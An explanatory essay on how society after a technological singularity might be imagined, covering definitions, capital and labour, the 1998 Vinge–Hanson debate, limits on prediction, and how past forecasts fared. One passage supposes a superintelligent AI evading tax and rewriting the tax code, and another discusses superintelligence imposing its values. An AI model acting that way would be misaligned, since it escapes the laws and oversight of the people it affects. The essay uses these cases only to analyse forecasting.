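# Imagining Society After a Technological Singularity: Methods and Limits

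## What a singularity is, and which present arrangements are in question

A technological singularity is the point at which minds more intelligent than humans drive technical progress, making change very fast. People who write about it usually mean artificial minds. If such minds arrive, machines could do all the work that people now do. Engineering does not settle whether anyone would still own the machines, whether people would still earn wages, use money and live under states that tax them, or how anyone could tell beforehand.

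Much of the discussion assumes that present institutions will survive a singularity. On *Dwarkesh Podcast* in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel discussed with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell how best to tax and redistribute the wealth that AI generates, and how countries outside the AI supply chain could get a share of it. Both questions make sense only if taxpayers, treasuries and countries still exist, as they may well do. Reasoning about such a future without taking them for granted is harder, and the difficulty is familiar. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a January 2025 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, takes its title from a remark, usually credited to the critic Fredric Jameson, that the end of the world is easier to imagine than the end of capitalism.

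### Three claims under one word

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term with Good's mechanism in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed several routes to greater-than-human minds (computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and improved biology). Vinge thought von Neumann had only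 ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he argued, there would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. AGI is enough to put wages in doubt, because an employer needs only a machine that does the job as well as a worker for less money. A police force or tax office might cope with AGI but be helpless against superintelligence. Superintelligence also differs from AGI in more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

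In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting on Vinge's essay, pointed out that people were using "the singularity" for at least three different claims. The first, which he called Verticality, is that technical progress becomes extremely fast. The second is that superintelligence comes into being. The third, Unpredictability, is that nobody before the event can know what will come after it. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings in the literature, including literally infinite progress, which few if any people believe in, but still finds Bostrom's three to be the main groups.

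Some of these claims can be true without the others. Sandberg describes a model in which machines become superintelligent without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. People notice differences near their own level much more easily than differences far below it, so the machines seem stuck for years and then seem to shoot past. Bostrom imagined the opposite case, in which factories assemble goods molecule by molecule but there is no superintelligence to design the goods. Progress would be very fast by today's standards, but Bostrom did not think it would amount to a singularity. Vinge, replying in the same year, agreed and treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He also denied that anything had to become infinite.

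Definitions disagree on whether a singularity must be unpredictable. Vinge wrote of an "opaque wall across the future", but Bostrom, quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), was "not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold." Some later definitions leave it out. *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires accelerated growth in some quantity and a resulting discontinuity in human history, while *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) defines the singularity by acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. A discontinuity is a much weaker condition than Vinge's wall, because a sharp break in history can still be partly foreseeable, as the effects of a war are.

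The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group working on AI safety, noted that the strong versions of these claims tend to contradict each other. For example, a forecaster who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI cannot also hold that nothing beyond that arrival is knowable. This history has damaged the term, and according to AISafety.info's *What are the differences between a singularity*, people who work on AI alignment no longer use it much. Separating the claims is still useful for questions about society, because we can reason about wages and states if we accept the claims about speed and superintelligence, but not if we accept the strong form of unpredictability.

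People who follow the field closely disagree about how near any of this is. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation from two weeks later, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50%.

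### Capital, labour and claims to things

Capital is everything productive that anyone can own, and the wealth that buys it. A bakery's capital includes its ovens, van, ordering software and building, as well as the savings that bought them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* defines labour as human mental and physical effort. The essay includes a later note on "capital" because many readers had taken the word to mean only money and had overlooked factories and data centres.

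Suppose the bakery has £300,000 a year left after paying for flour and power, and £200,000 of it goes to the staff. The labour share is then two thirds, and the capital share, which goes to the owner, is one third. Economists calculate the same two shares for whole countries. If self-running ovens replace the last baker, the labour share falls to zero. But staff can earn more in total even as their share falls. If the bakery's income grew to £3 million while the labour share dropped to a tenth, the staff would take home £300,000 instead of £200,000. Predicting poverty from a collapsing labour share therefore requires a further argument about growth and about who owns the ovens.

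Ownership consists of property rights, which are claims to control and benefit from a thing. These claims count as rights only if other people respect them or some power enforces them. For example, a bicycle outside a village shop is safe mostly because the neighbours leave it alone, while a flat in a large city is safe because a registry records the owner and a court will evict a squatter. For ownership to continue after a singularity, somebody or something would still have to respect or enforce these claims.

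Some things stay scarce no matter how much machines produce. A positional good is one whose value depends on others having less of it, such as first place in a race or the only house on a headland. Machines could make a million perfect copies of a painting, but there would still be only one original. Astral Codex Ten predicts that very old artefacts and land on Earth will remain positional goods among people who have everything else they want. So abundance alone does not end buying and selling, though it may greatly reduce them.

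### Six arrangements and the human facts under them

Six arrangements largely determine who gets what today and who gives the orders: wage labour, private ownership of productive property, money and markets, firms, territorial states, and the separate human person as holder of rights and heir. Each depends on facts about human beings so ordinary that people seldom write them down.

Under wage labour, people sell their time and skill to an employer. The employer has to keep paying because the law forbids buying the worker outright, and has to pay a lot for rare skill because nobody can copy the person who has it. Only the second constraint is biological, since slave societies did buy workers. A surgeon takes some thirty years to raise and train, but a program that did the surgeon's work could run on as many machines as its owner bought. Sandberg infers from existing growth models that extremely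 rapid growth becomes likely once such "mental capital" is copyable. Vinge already expected true technological unemployment on the way to the singularity, with an ever smaller elite doing productive work.

Private ownership of productive property gives a person or group control over a farm, a patent or a power station, and over whatever it earns. It assumes that owners are clearly distinct from the things they own. So far, people have had to supply the purposes for their tools, because no tool has had purposes of its own that anyone needed to take into account, but that could change. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay from February 2026, raises the case of AIs that have their own preferences and own capital themselves. Vinge had written more briefly in 1998 that anyone arguing from economic return would need to consider "just who (or what)" was getting the return.

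Strangers can trade through money and markets without knowing much about each other. A baker can learn from the price of flour that grain is short without ever hearing about the drought. This is useful because human wants and knowledge are spread across many people, who can convey only a little of either by talking and making offers. The arrangement also assumes that production ultimately serves a human consumer. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* observes that standard economic models ground all value in human preferences. Minds that could read one another directly might have less need of prices, but a large population of AIs with different aims might need them as much as people do.

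A firm puts many people under one management and a set of lasting contracts, so an airline, for example, does not have to rehire its pilots every day. Firms exist because one person can do only a few things well, and because employees have interests of their own. Those separate interests are why firms spend so much on hiring, supervising and rewarding people. A firm would not need to interview a thousand copies of one program. If the copies also shared an aim, they would need little supervision, and it is hard to say what would remain of the firm besides its legal name. But the copies might not keep the same aim once they had different experiences.

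Territorial states claim the sole right to make and enforce law within their borders. They can do so because each person is in one place at a time, where an official can find them. States have also had reasons to treat people decently, because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Astral Codex Ten reports the argument that a strong economy required an educated and fairly independent workforce, which then demanded democracy and a share of the proceeds. According to this argument, cheap AI labour removes much of that pressure. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues more broadly that labour-replacing AI weakens the incentives to care about people at all.

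The last of the six arrangements is that law and politics treat each human being as one separate person, with one vote and one set of property titles that pass to others at death. This works because people are countable and mortal, and have few children. A fortune that passes to four children, and from each of them to four more, is in sixteen parts within two generations. If people stopped dying, or if a rich person could raise a thousand children with artificial wombs and robot nannies (an example from Astral Codex Ten), inheritance would work very differently. If minds could be copied, the law would have to settle how many votes the copies have. Vinge saw a puzzle even in a single mind that lived indefinitely, because it would have to keep growing and might eventually have little fellow-feeling with the person it began as. A court would have to decide whether it still owned that person's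 house.

An arrangement can outlast the fact that originally supported it. Britain still has a monarch, for example, long after Parliament took over governing. When one of these human facts no longer holds, we lose one reason to expect the arrangement to continue. Anyone who still expects it to continue needs a different reason, which could be habit, law, the interests of those who gain from it, or how people have built the machines.

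### What will happen, what could happen, what would be good

Discussions of life after a singularity can easily confuse three kinds of question, as the example of wages shows. The first is whether most adults will live on wages in 2070, which calls for a probability. The second is whether a society without wages could work, and a single coherent description of one would show that it could. The third is whether such a society would be better than the present one. That depends on what people value, so facts about machines alone cannot settle it.

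The methods for imagining society after a singularity suit different questions. An economic model gives conditional answers: if machines can do every task and today's owners keep their property, wages will behave in a certain way. This shows what could happen, but it is evidence of what will happen only to the extent that there is reason to believe the conditions. Checking other people's forecasts for hidden assumptions often reveals that their predictions are conditional too. Historical comparison is used to predict what will happen, as are arguments from selection, the process by which types that grow or copy themselves faster come to make up most of a population. Neither can show that the outcome is good, since things can spread for reasons unrelated to their merits. Utopian writing can show that an arrangement is conceivable and argue that it is attractive, but it doesn't estimate how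 likely the arrangement is. Scenario exercises also explore what could happen. Vinge admitted that the scenarios in the 1998 reply were not consistent with one another, but valued such scenarios for the symptoms they suggest watching for.

One argument would reconnect these questions. Bostrom reasoned in the 1998 comment that a superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, and that its creators would be in a position to influence those values. On that view, a forecaster should study what the creators are likely to think good. But the argument holds only if somebody's values determine the outcome. If many independent agents compete, the result may be a world that none of them would have chosen. For that case, Bostrom turned to economic rationality to predict some of what the agents would do.

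## Whether anything can be known about what comes after

Vinge came closest to defending the strong form of Unpredictability, Bostrom's third claim, and he started from a problem he faced as a science fiction writer.

### The opaque wall

Writers of hard science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do and set their stories in that future. In 1993 Vinge reported that more and more of them felt there was a wall across the future that they could not see past. They had once placed superhuman civilisations millions of years away, which left time for galactic empires run by recognisable people. Once they expected greater-than-human minds within decades, even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to an age after humans. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, Vinge said that some authors get round this by inventing a disaster that sets technology back to a level they can describe,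 while others keep the superhuman minds offstage. Vinge's own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* divides the galaxy into zones that restrict progress to different degrees.

A novelist's failure to imagine life after the singularity is weak evidence that it can't be known, and Vinge relied mainly on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests variants on living animals over many generations. Humans can test alternatives in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations much faster would be about as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for minds like ours that only run faster. Strongly superhuman minds would also exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves. Contracts and votes assume isolated minds that stay the same. Vinge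 thought that even our ideas of good and evil assume this, and so would fit such a world badly.

Vinge's 1993 essay mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees. He made the better-known comparison with goldfish later. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and the interviewer were doing that afternoon. His strongest wording is in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), where he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point."

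Vinge also told Orban about an early reply from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he met at a conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he expected to take part in the change and to find it smooth and clear. Vinge accepted that the wall might not matter to people who became smarter along the way, but that doesn't help anyone trying to describe the result now.

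The argument is also in tension with itself, because someone who can say that future minds will communicate at high bandwidth and merge parts of themselves already knows something about them.

### The 1998 debate

Conversations about the singularity tended to wander, and the economist Robin Hanson wanted one that stayed focused on testing Vinge's claims. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. A two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

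In his comment, Bostrom pointed out that the strong claim removes any reason to try to make the world after a singularity go well. If nobody can know anything about that world, nobody can know how present actions will affect it. The claim could still be true, but nobody can consistently hold it and also try to steer the outcome. Vinge did want to steer it. He wrote in his 1993 essay that people are free to set the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge may not be clear. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) later made a similar point against two authors who had called prediction irrelevant to preparing for the future and recommended learning from experience instead. He argued that experience is useful only if we can predict that its lessons will still apply.

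Bostrom also offered some predictions. Besides appealing to economic rationality, he expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The most ambitious prediction, which he called the track hypothesis, develops his argument about the creators' values. It runs as follows:

1. List the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when they create the first superintelligence.
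2. For each value, describe the state of the world that contains as much of it as possible. This state is an attractor, meaning that once events head towards it they continue until they arrive.
3. Predict that the world will settle into one of these few states.

The hypothesis assumes that the creators give the machine the values they intended. Bostrom treated failure to do this as a serious mistake and reasoned mostly about cases where it is avoided, but a forecaster has to estimate its probability. Even if the hypothesis is true, it may reveal little about institutions. Bostrom conceded that we might know the winning value and still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter maximises it. If the value were the total amount of pleasure, firms and money would survive only if they were the best way to produce it, and nobody knows whether they would be. If the value included respect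 for existing property titles, private ownership would be much more likely to survive.

In his comment, Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison. He argued that minds do not fall on a single scale on which each is unable to understand those well above it. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to lack abstract thought altogether. Humans have general language, which can describe a wide range of possible minds, including ones more capable than their own. Groups also understand things that none of their members do. Hanson allowed that the best account of future minds might need new concepts, but saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. He expected our view of the future to blur gradually into many possibilities, as it always has, with no sharp limit on what we can foresee.

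This is a good argument that we could follow an explanation if someone gave us one. Forecasting is harder, because the forecaster has to come up with the explanation alone. A student can follow a proof that she would never have found herself. So Hanson's point weakens the claim that the future is incomprehensible more than the claim that it is unpredictable.

The programmer Hal Finney argued on the email list that we might predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter to us while missing nearly everything else about them, much as insects do with people. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it treats any large animal as a possible threat, which works because some people do catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us on similarly crude models. However, the butterfly's rule evolved over millions of years of encounters with large animals, whereas people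 have no past encounters with superintelligence to learn from. The rule also doesn't protect butterflies from human threats that don't resemble an approaching animal, such as a farmer ploughing up their meadow.

In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still felt drawn to the strong claim but defended a weaker one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He had also come to take seriously a more familiar kind of superhuman, with a conscious part no deeper than a person's but extraordinarily good intuition. When Hanson begged him to rebuke fans who scolded others for analysing the future, Vinge answered that he liked to speculate himself, and that speculating would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly. He kept to the milder wording in his slides for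 *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), where he described what comes after as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable".

A "less knowable" future can still be partly known. Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree, so ruling out even one scenario counts as knowing something. In the 1998 debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen made the same point using the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to give a Clinton victory a very high probability.

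### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Two older philosophical arguments set limits on prediction without mentioning machines. Karl Popper aimed the first at historicism, his name for the view that science can predict the course of history. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his outline of the argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that we cannot predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He concludes that we cannot predict the future course of human history.

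Popper's argument depends mostly on its second premise. To predict the content of a discovery, a forecaster would have to know it already, and then it would no longer be a future discovery. But Popper's conclusion applies to history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. He accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's prediction that a rent ceiling will cause a shortage of flats. Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, which holds that he described tendencies that were never inevitable. A forecast that wages will fall if machines do every job more cheaply is also conditional, and it doesn't require knowing how the machines work. Still, Popper's argument limits forecasts about society after a singularity more than forecasts about society before one, because much more new knowledge would appear each year that could upset them.

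Alasdair MacIntyre developed the second argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it. So nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

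For social arrangements, this makes endings easier to predict than replacements. A monk in 1200 could have predicted that feudal dues would disappear, since he had the concept, but he could not have predicted the limited company without first thinking of it. Today we can ask whether wage labour will end, but if its successor depends on an idea nobody has had, we can't yet forecast it. MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out someone having that idea, though, and once a utopian writer has described a new arrangement, others can ask how likely it is.

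MacIntyre thought social life was partly predictable. People keep to timetables, large populations show stable statistics, and natural causes limit what anyone can do. After a singularity, statistics about human behaviour may be of little use in predicting what non-human minds will do, but natural causes would limit those minds too.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the 1998 commentators, later used chess to explain how we can predict something about an intelligence greater than our own. A weak player facing a grandmaster can be confident that she will lose but have no idea how. If she could predict each of the grandmaster's moves, she could play them herself and would be just as strong.

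Chess ratings can predict results without any information about openings or tactics. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a 400-point gap, this is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the weaker player should expect about nine points over a hundred games.

A chess player can predict that she will lose to a grandmaster because she knows what counts as winning, knows that her opponent wants to win, and can be sure that the rules will not change during the game. If the grandmaster were trying to let a child win, greater skill would make the grandmaster more likely to lose. Similarly, if an AI far more capable than a tax office wants to avoid paying tax, we can expect it to succeed without knowing how. If we don't know whether it wants to avoid tax, we can infer almost nothing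 from its ability about how much it will pay. The rules are also less secure than in chess, since a powerful enough AI could rewrite the tax code.

Predictions about the distant future are not necessarily less reliable than predictions about the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to guess one hour into a journey, though we can be fairly sure she will have arrived after five. It is hard to apply this reasoning to societies because we would first have to find out whether they are heading toward a particular end state.

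### Physical limits

The laws of physics are the best candidates for rules that no player can change. Around the start of 2026, an essay by Phil Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel on capital in the distant future led Hanson and Andrew Cote to disagree about how much these laws help in predicting that future. Cote objected to the assumption that it would consist of rockets, robots and Dyson swarms, which are vast fleets of solar collectors around a star. In 1850, he wrote, someone could just as well have said that any nation without massive coal reserves would be desperately poor in two hundred years. Hanson replied that we know a lot more than people did in 1850. More likely than not, nothing can travel or exert influence faster than light, thermodynamics limits how much work anyone can get done, and we roughly know the main sources of usable energy.

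There is some historical support for Cote's view. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly lit the Earth for less than 500 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. His reasoning was sound for the energy sources he knew, but he did not know about nuclear fusion. He did add that unknown sources might change the answer.

But Hanson is right that our position has improved, and we can estimate by how much. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² gives the total energy in a kilogram of anything as about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which is three billion times as much. Nobody in 1850 knew this limit existed. Fusing hydrogen, which we already understand, releases about 0.7% of the total, so the best any future technology could do with the same kilogram is about 140 times better. New physics could overturn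 this limit, but a forecaster who relies on that is betting against very well-tested theories.

Some physical limits have social consequences. Light needs about 0.067 seconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth by the shortest route along the surface. To a mind that thought a million times faster than ours, the speed Vinge used in an example, that would feel like eighteen and a half hours. Such minds could not run a worldwide market with a single live price or govern the whole planet minute by minute from one office, because information from the far side of the Earth would be most of a day old by their standards. The nearest star beyond the Sun is over four light years away, so even we would wait more than eight years for an answer to a question sent there.

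These limits rule out some arrangements but do not determine which of the others will occur. Bostrom conjectures that if research continues, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, but adds that they will not necessarily use it. In 1998, Nielsen was optimistic about finding limits that even a dominant AI would face, but was not sure that we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

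### Possibilities nobody has listed

The forecaster of 1850 in Cote's example never thinks of nuclear power, and so cannot even judge it unlikely. Ignorance of possibilities one has never conceived is called unawareness. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent unawareness because the theory starts with a complete list of possibilities whose probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster asks what most people will live on once machines can do all the work. She thinks of three answers, and gives 50% to returns on capital people own, 30% to payments from the state, and 20% to wages from jobs kept for humans. Then she reads a story in which AIs own nearly everything and pay people an allowance. She had never thought of this, and now gives it 20%. How should she change the other three probabilities?

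In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities should make room for the new one while keeping their proportions to one another. Here each shrinks by a fifth, to 40%, 24% and 16%, so the ratio of capital to state payments is still five to three. The name comes from running ordinary Bayesian learning backwards. In ordinary learning, if she had found out that wages were impossible, their 20% would have gone to the other two answers in the same ratio, giving 62.5% and 37.5%.

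The rule does not determine how much probability to give the new possibility, so the forecaster had to choose 20% herself. It can also give the wrong proportions. She might realise from the story that AIs could outbid people for capital, which lowers the probability of people living on their own capital more than the probability of them living on state payments. For reasons like this, the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality.

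A more cautious forecaster reserves some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of". Suppose she starts with 40% for capital, 24% for state payments, 16% for wages and 20% for the catch-all. Then she learns that a large country has abolished the inheritance of company shares. She judges that this had a 30% chance of happening if state payments is the right answer, and a 10% chance under each of the other two named answers. To update, she also needs its chance under the catch-all, which she can't estimate because she doesn't know what the catch-all contains. If that chance were zero, state payments would rise to 56%, but if it were 100%, they would fall to 22%. She can still say that state payments are now 1.8 times as likely as capital, because the catch-all doesn't affect that ratio.

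A forecaster can compare the futures she has thought of even when she cannot say how likely any of them is overall. To say that, she would need to know how much probability to reserve for futures she has not thought of, and the best evidence is how often earlier forecasters left out what actually happened.

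## How people imagine future societies, and how past forecasts fared

The saying that the end of the world is easier to imagine than the end of capitalism is a psychological claim that experiments could test. Jameson first put it tentatively. In the introduction to *The Seeds of Time* (1994), he wrote that people seem to find the ruin of the earth and of nature easier to imagine than the breakdown of late capitalism, and added that "perhaps that is due to some weakness in our imaginations." O'Toole (2019) identified this version in a message to the American Dialect Society's email list. By the time Jameson (2003) wrote the essay *Future City*, the line had its familiar short form, and he credited it to "someone".

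In *Capitalist Realism* (2009), the British critic Mark Fisher explained the saying by arguing that people have come to treat capitalism as simply what is realistic. In his view, it has had no visible rival since the Soviet bloc fell, so younger people have never seen anything else working. It also absorbs protest by selling it, as when a studio makes money from a film with a corporate villain. His opening example was *Children of Men*, a film in which no more children are being born but coffee chains still trade alongside internment camps. *Capitalism is the End of the World* explains the other half of the saying, arguing that catastrophe is easy to imagine because capitalism already makes most people live with it.

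The Serving Library (2025) objects that it is unfair to compare imagining the end of the world with imagining the end of capitalism, since everyone has watched the planet explode on screen many times. Imagining the end of capitalism also requires working out how daily life would continue, including who would collect the rubbish, which someone imagining an asteroid strike can leave out.

A fairer test would ask people to describe an ordinary week in two societies, one rebuilding after a catastrophe and one without private ownership of productive property. Judges unaware of the test's purpose would score the descriptions for detail and consistency. If the saying is right, descriptions of the second society should score lower, even among people who have read as many utopias as they have seen disaster films. If Fisher's explanation is right, people who remember living in a socialist state should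 do better than those who don't. Psychologists' experiments so far have been less direct.

### Animals from other planets

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published studies in which people invented animals for a distant planet. Their creatures mostly had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, like animals on Earth, even when Ward told them to use their wildest imagination. He found the same tendency in the work of science-fiction authors.

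To find out where such ideas come from, Ward and colleagues later asked 71 students to draw an animal from a planet very different from Earth and then write down what had influenced them. Forty-five of the students (63%) named at least one specific Earth animal. Another 30 students had listed the first 20 animals that came to mind, and their lists included all but three (goldfish, pterodactyl and slug) of the 32 animals the first group named. The animals listed by the most students were also the most likely to be used as models for new ones. Ward's explanation is that people usually alter the first familiar example they think of. Someone who invents an economy this way would start with the one they live in and perhaps replace the workers with robots but keep the firm and its shareholders.

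However, the instructions may cause part of the effect. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* points out that such experiments prompt people with familiar categories, and used groups of abstract shapes instead. The word "animal" brings cats and dogs to mind, and "economy" probably brings wages and prices. Familiar features may also be correct. Eyes evolved many times on Earth, so animals elsewhere may well have them. The experiments show where people's ideas come from, but we need other evidence to judge whether those ideas are wrong.

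### The end of history illusion

People may also underestimate change because they think most of it is behind them. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people about changes in themselves. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire, then filled it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared people's predictions at each age with the memories of people ten years older, so both covered the same decade of life. For example, 28-year-olds remembered changing more since they were 18 than 18-year-olds expected to change by 28. The gap was about the same at every age.

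The researchers found similar gaps for values, among 2,717 people, and for preferences such as favourite food and best friend, among 7,130. In a study of 170 people, one group said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while the other would pay $80 to see, that week, the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. Jarrett (2013) replied in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the second group knew things the first could not, such as whether the band's later albums were any good.

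The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a more serious objection, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Suppose your extraversion score is 50 out of 100 and you expect it to move by 15 points, but you have no idea in which direction. Your best single prediction is 50, which the study would record as a prediction of no change.

The study measured predicted change as |*c* − E(*p*)|, where *c* is the current score, *p* is the future score, and E is the average over everything the person thinks might happen. The change people experience averages E|*c* − *p*|, which is never smaller and is usually larger, so the study could find a gap even if everyone's expectations were perfectly accurate. The questions about preferences have a related problem. If you think each of your five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, the best answer for each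 is "same", even though you expect two of them to change.

Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and again people predicted less change than others remembered. But comparing predictions with memories can't show whether the predictions were too low or the memories exaggerated, so it helps to follow the same people over time.

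Two studies of the same long-running American survey disagree about whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change. Harris and Busseri (2019) concluded that most people either predicted the change correctly or expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, concluded the opposite. They pointed out that average satisfaction can stay nearly constant while individuals' satisfaction changes, just as the average height of the lifts in a skyscraper hardly changes while every lift is moving. Individuals' satisfaction did change more than they had predicted. But the participants had again given single numbers as predictions, so Ellenberg's objection still applies.

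*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) found an error that this objection does not explain. The researchers followed 155 students for a year and 203 others for four months around graduation. On average, the students expected to improve more than they did. In the first group, those whose ratings of their own personality fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings fell by an average of 12.3 points. These young adults expected to change, but mostly did not allow for getting worse.

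### From persons to societies

Jarrett asked whether any such bias extends to human culture in general. Predicting your own personality in ten years is quite different from predicting property law in fifty, and there is less research on how people picture society. Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, surveyed 572 people in 24 countries over the web. For the typical respondent, the word "future" meant a point ten years away, and people's ability to imagine it went "dark" after 15 to 20 years. In four experiments, Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, found that people rely on scripts and stereotypes more when they picture future events than when they remember past ones. That fits Ward's account, since a stereotype is an example that comes to mind easily.

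In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked 595 people in eight studies to imagine society in 2050 after one change, such as the legalisation of marijuana or a religious group gaining power. The task did not require participants to consider wages, money or the state. *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics* (2025) reports that people often expect human agency to grow while communities become less cohesive, unless people act together to prevent it.

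Ease of imagining may also matter less than Jameson's saying suggests. *Things could be better* (Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery, 2022) found that people asked how things could be different usually describe improvements, even though they find it easier to think of ways things could be worse. If the same is true of whole societies, the ease of imagining disaster doesn't explain why people offer so few alternatives to capitalism.

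People can now also ask a language model for ideas, which might widen or narrow the range of futures they describe. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who could use a model's ideas wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, most called it a river or a weaver. Both results suggest narrowing, though neither study asked for descriptions of future societies.

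### Bellamy, Keynes and Kahn

In his bestselling novel *Looking Backward* (1888), Edward Bellamy imagined the end of capitalism and described in great detail a socialist America in the year 2000. The economist John Maynard Keynes looked a century ahead in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute think tank, published *The Year 2000* in 1967. National Journal's *False Prophets* (1999) reviewed Bellamy's and Kahn's predictions for 2000.

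| Forecast | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology and living standards** | | |
| Bellamy, for 2000 | Sermons and music reach people at home by wire | Happened, mostly by radio and television |
| Bellamy, for 2000 | Ordinary Americans live to 85 or 90 | Partly right: life expectancy was about 77 |
| Keynes, for 2030 | Living standards rise four to eight times | On course: roughly five times in Britain and seven in the United States |
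| Kahn, for 2000 | Wide use of computers, pagers and satellite television | Happened |
| Kahn, for 2000 | Human hibernation and control of the weather | Did not happen |
| **Institutions** | | |
| Bellamy, for 2000 | No money, jails or lawyers | The United States had all three, with nearly two million prisoners |
| Bellamy, for 2000 | Women are financially independent | Largely happened, but mainly through wages |
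| Keynes, for 2030 | A fifteen-hour working week | Far off: the average is over 30 hours in both countries |
| Kahn, for 2000 | The Soviet Union still exists | It broke up in 1991 |
| Kahn, for the 1990s | As many as 50 countries may have access to nuclear weapons | About eight had them |

In Bellamy's novel, the state gives every citizen an equal share of the nation's yearly product, and a card records how much of it they have spent. Bellamy is often praised for predicting the credit card, and he did foresee the card itself. But real credit cards let people borrow from private banks at interest, which is almost the opposite of the arrangement he imagined.

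Keynes's prediction about living standards required growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year, compounded over a century. He made it conditional on no important wars and no important increase in population, but it has held up despite both. His prediction of a fifteen-hour week also assumed that people would use most of the extra wealth to work less, and they have used much of it to buy more. Keynes recognized one reason they might do so when he noted that the desire to feel superior to other people may have no limit. That desire gives many positional goods their value.

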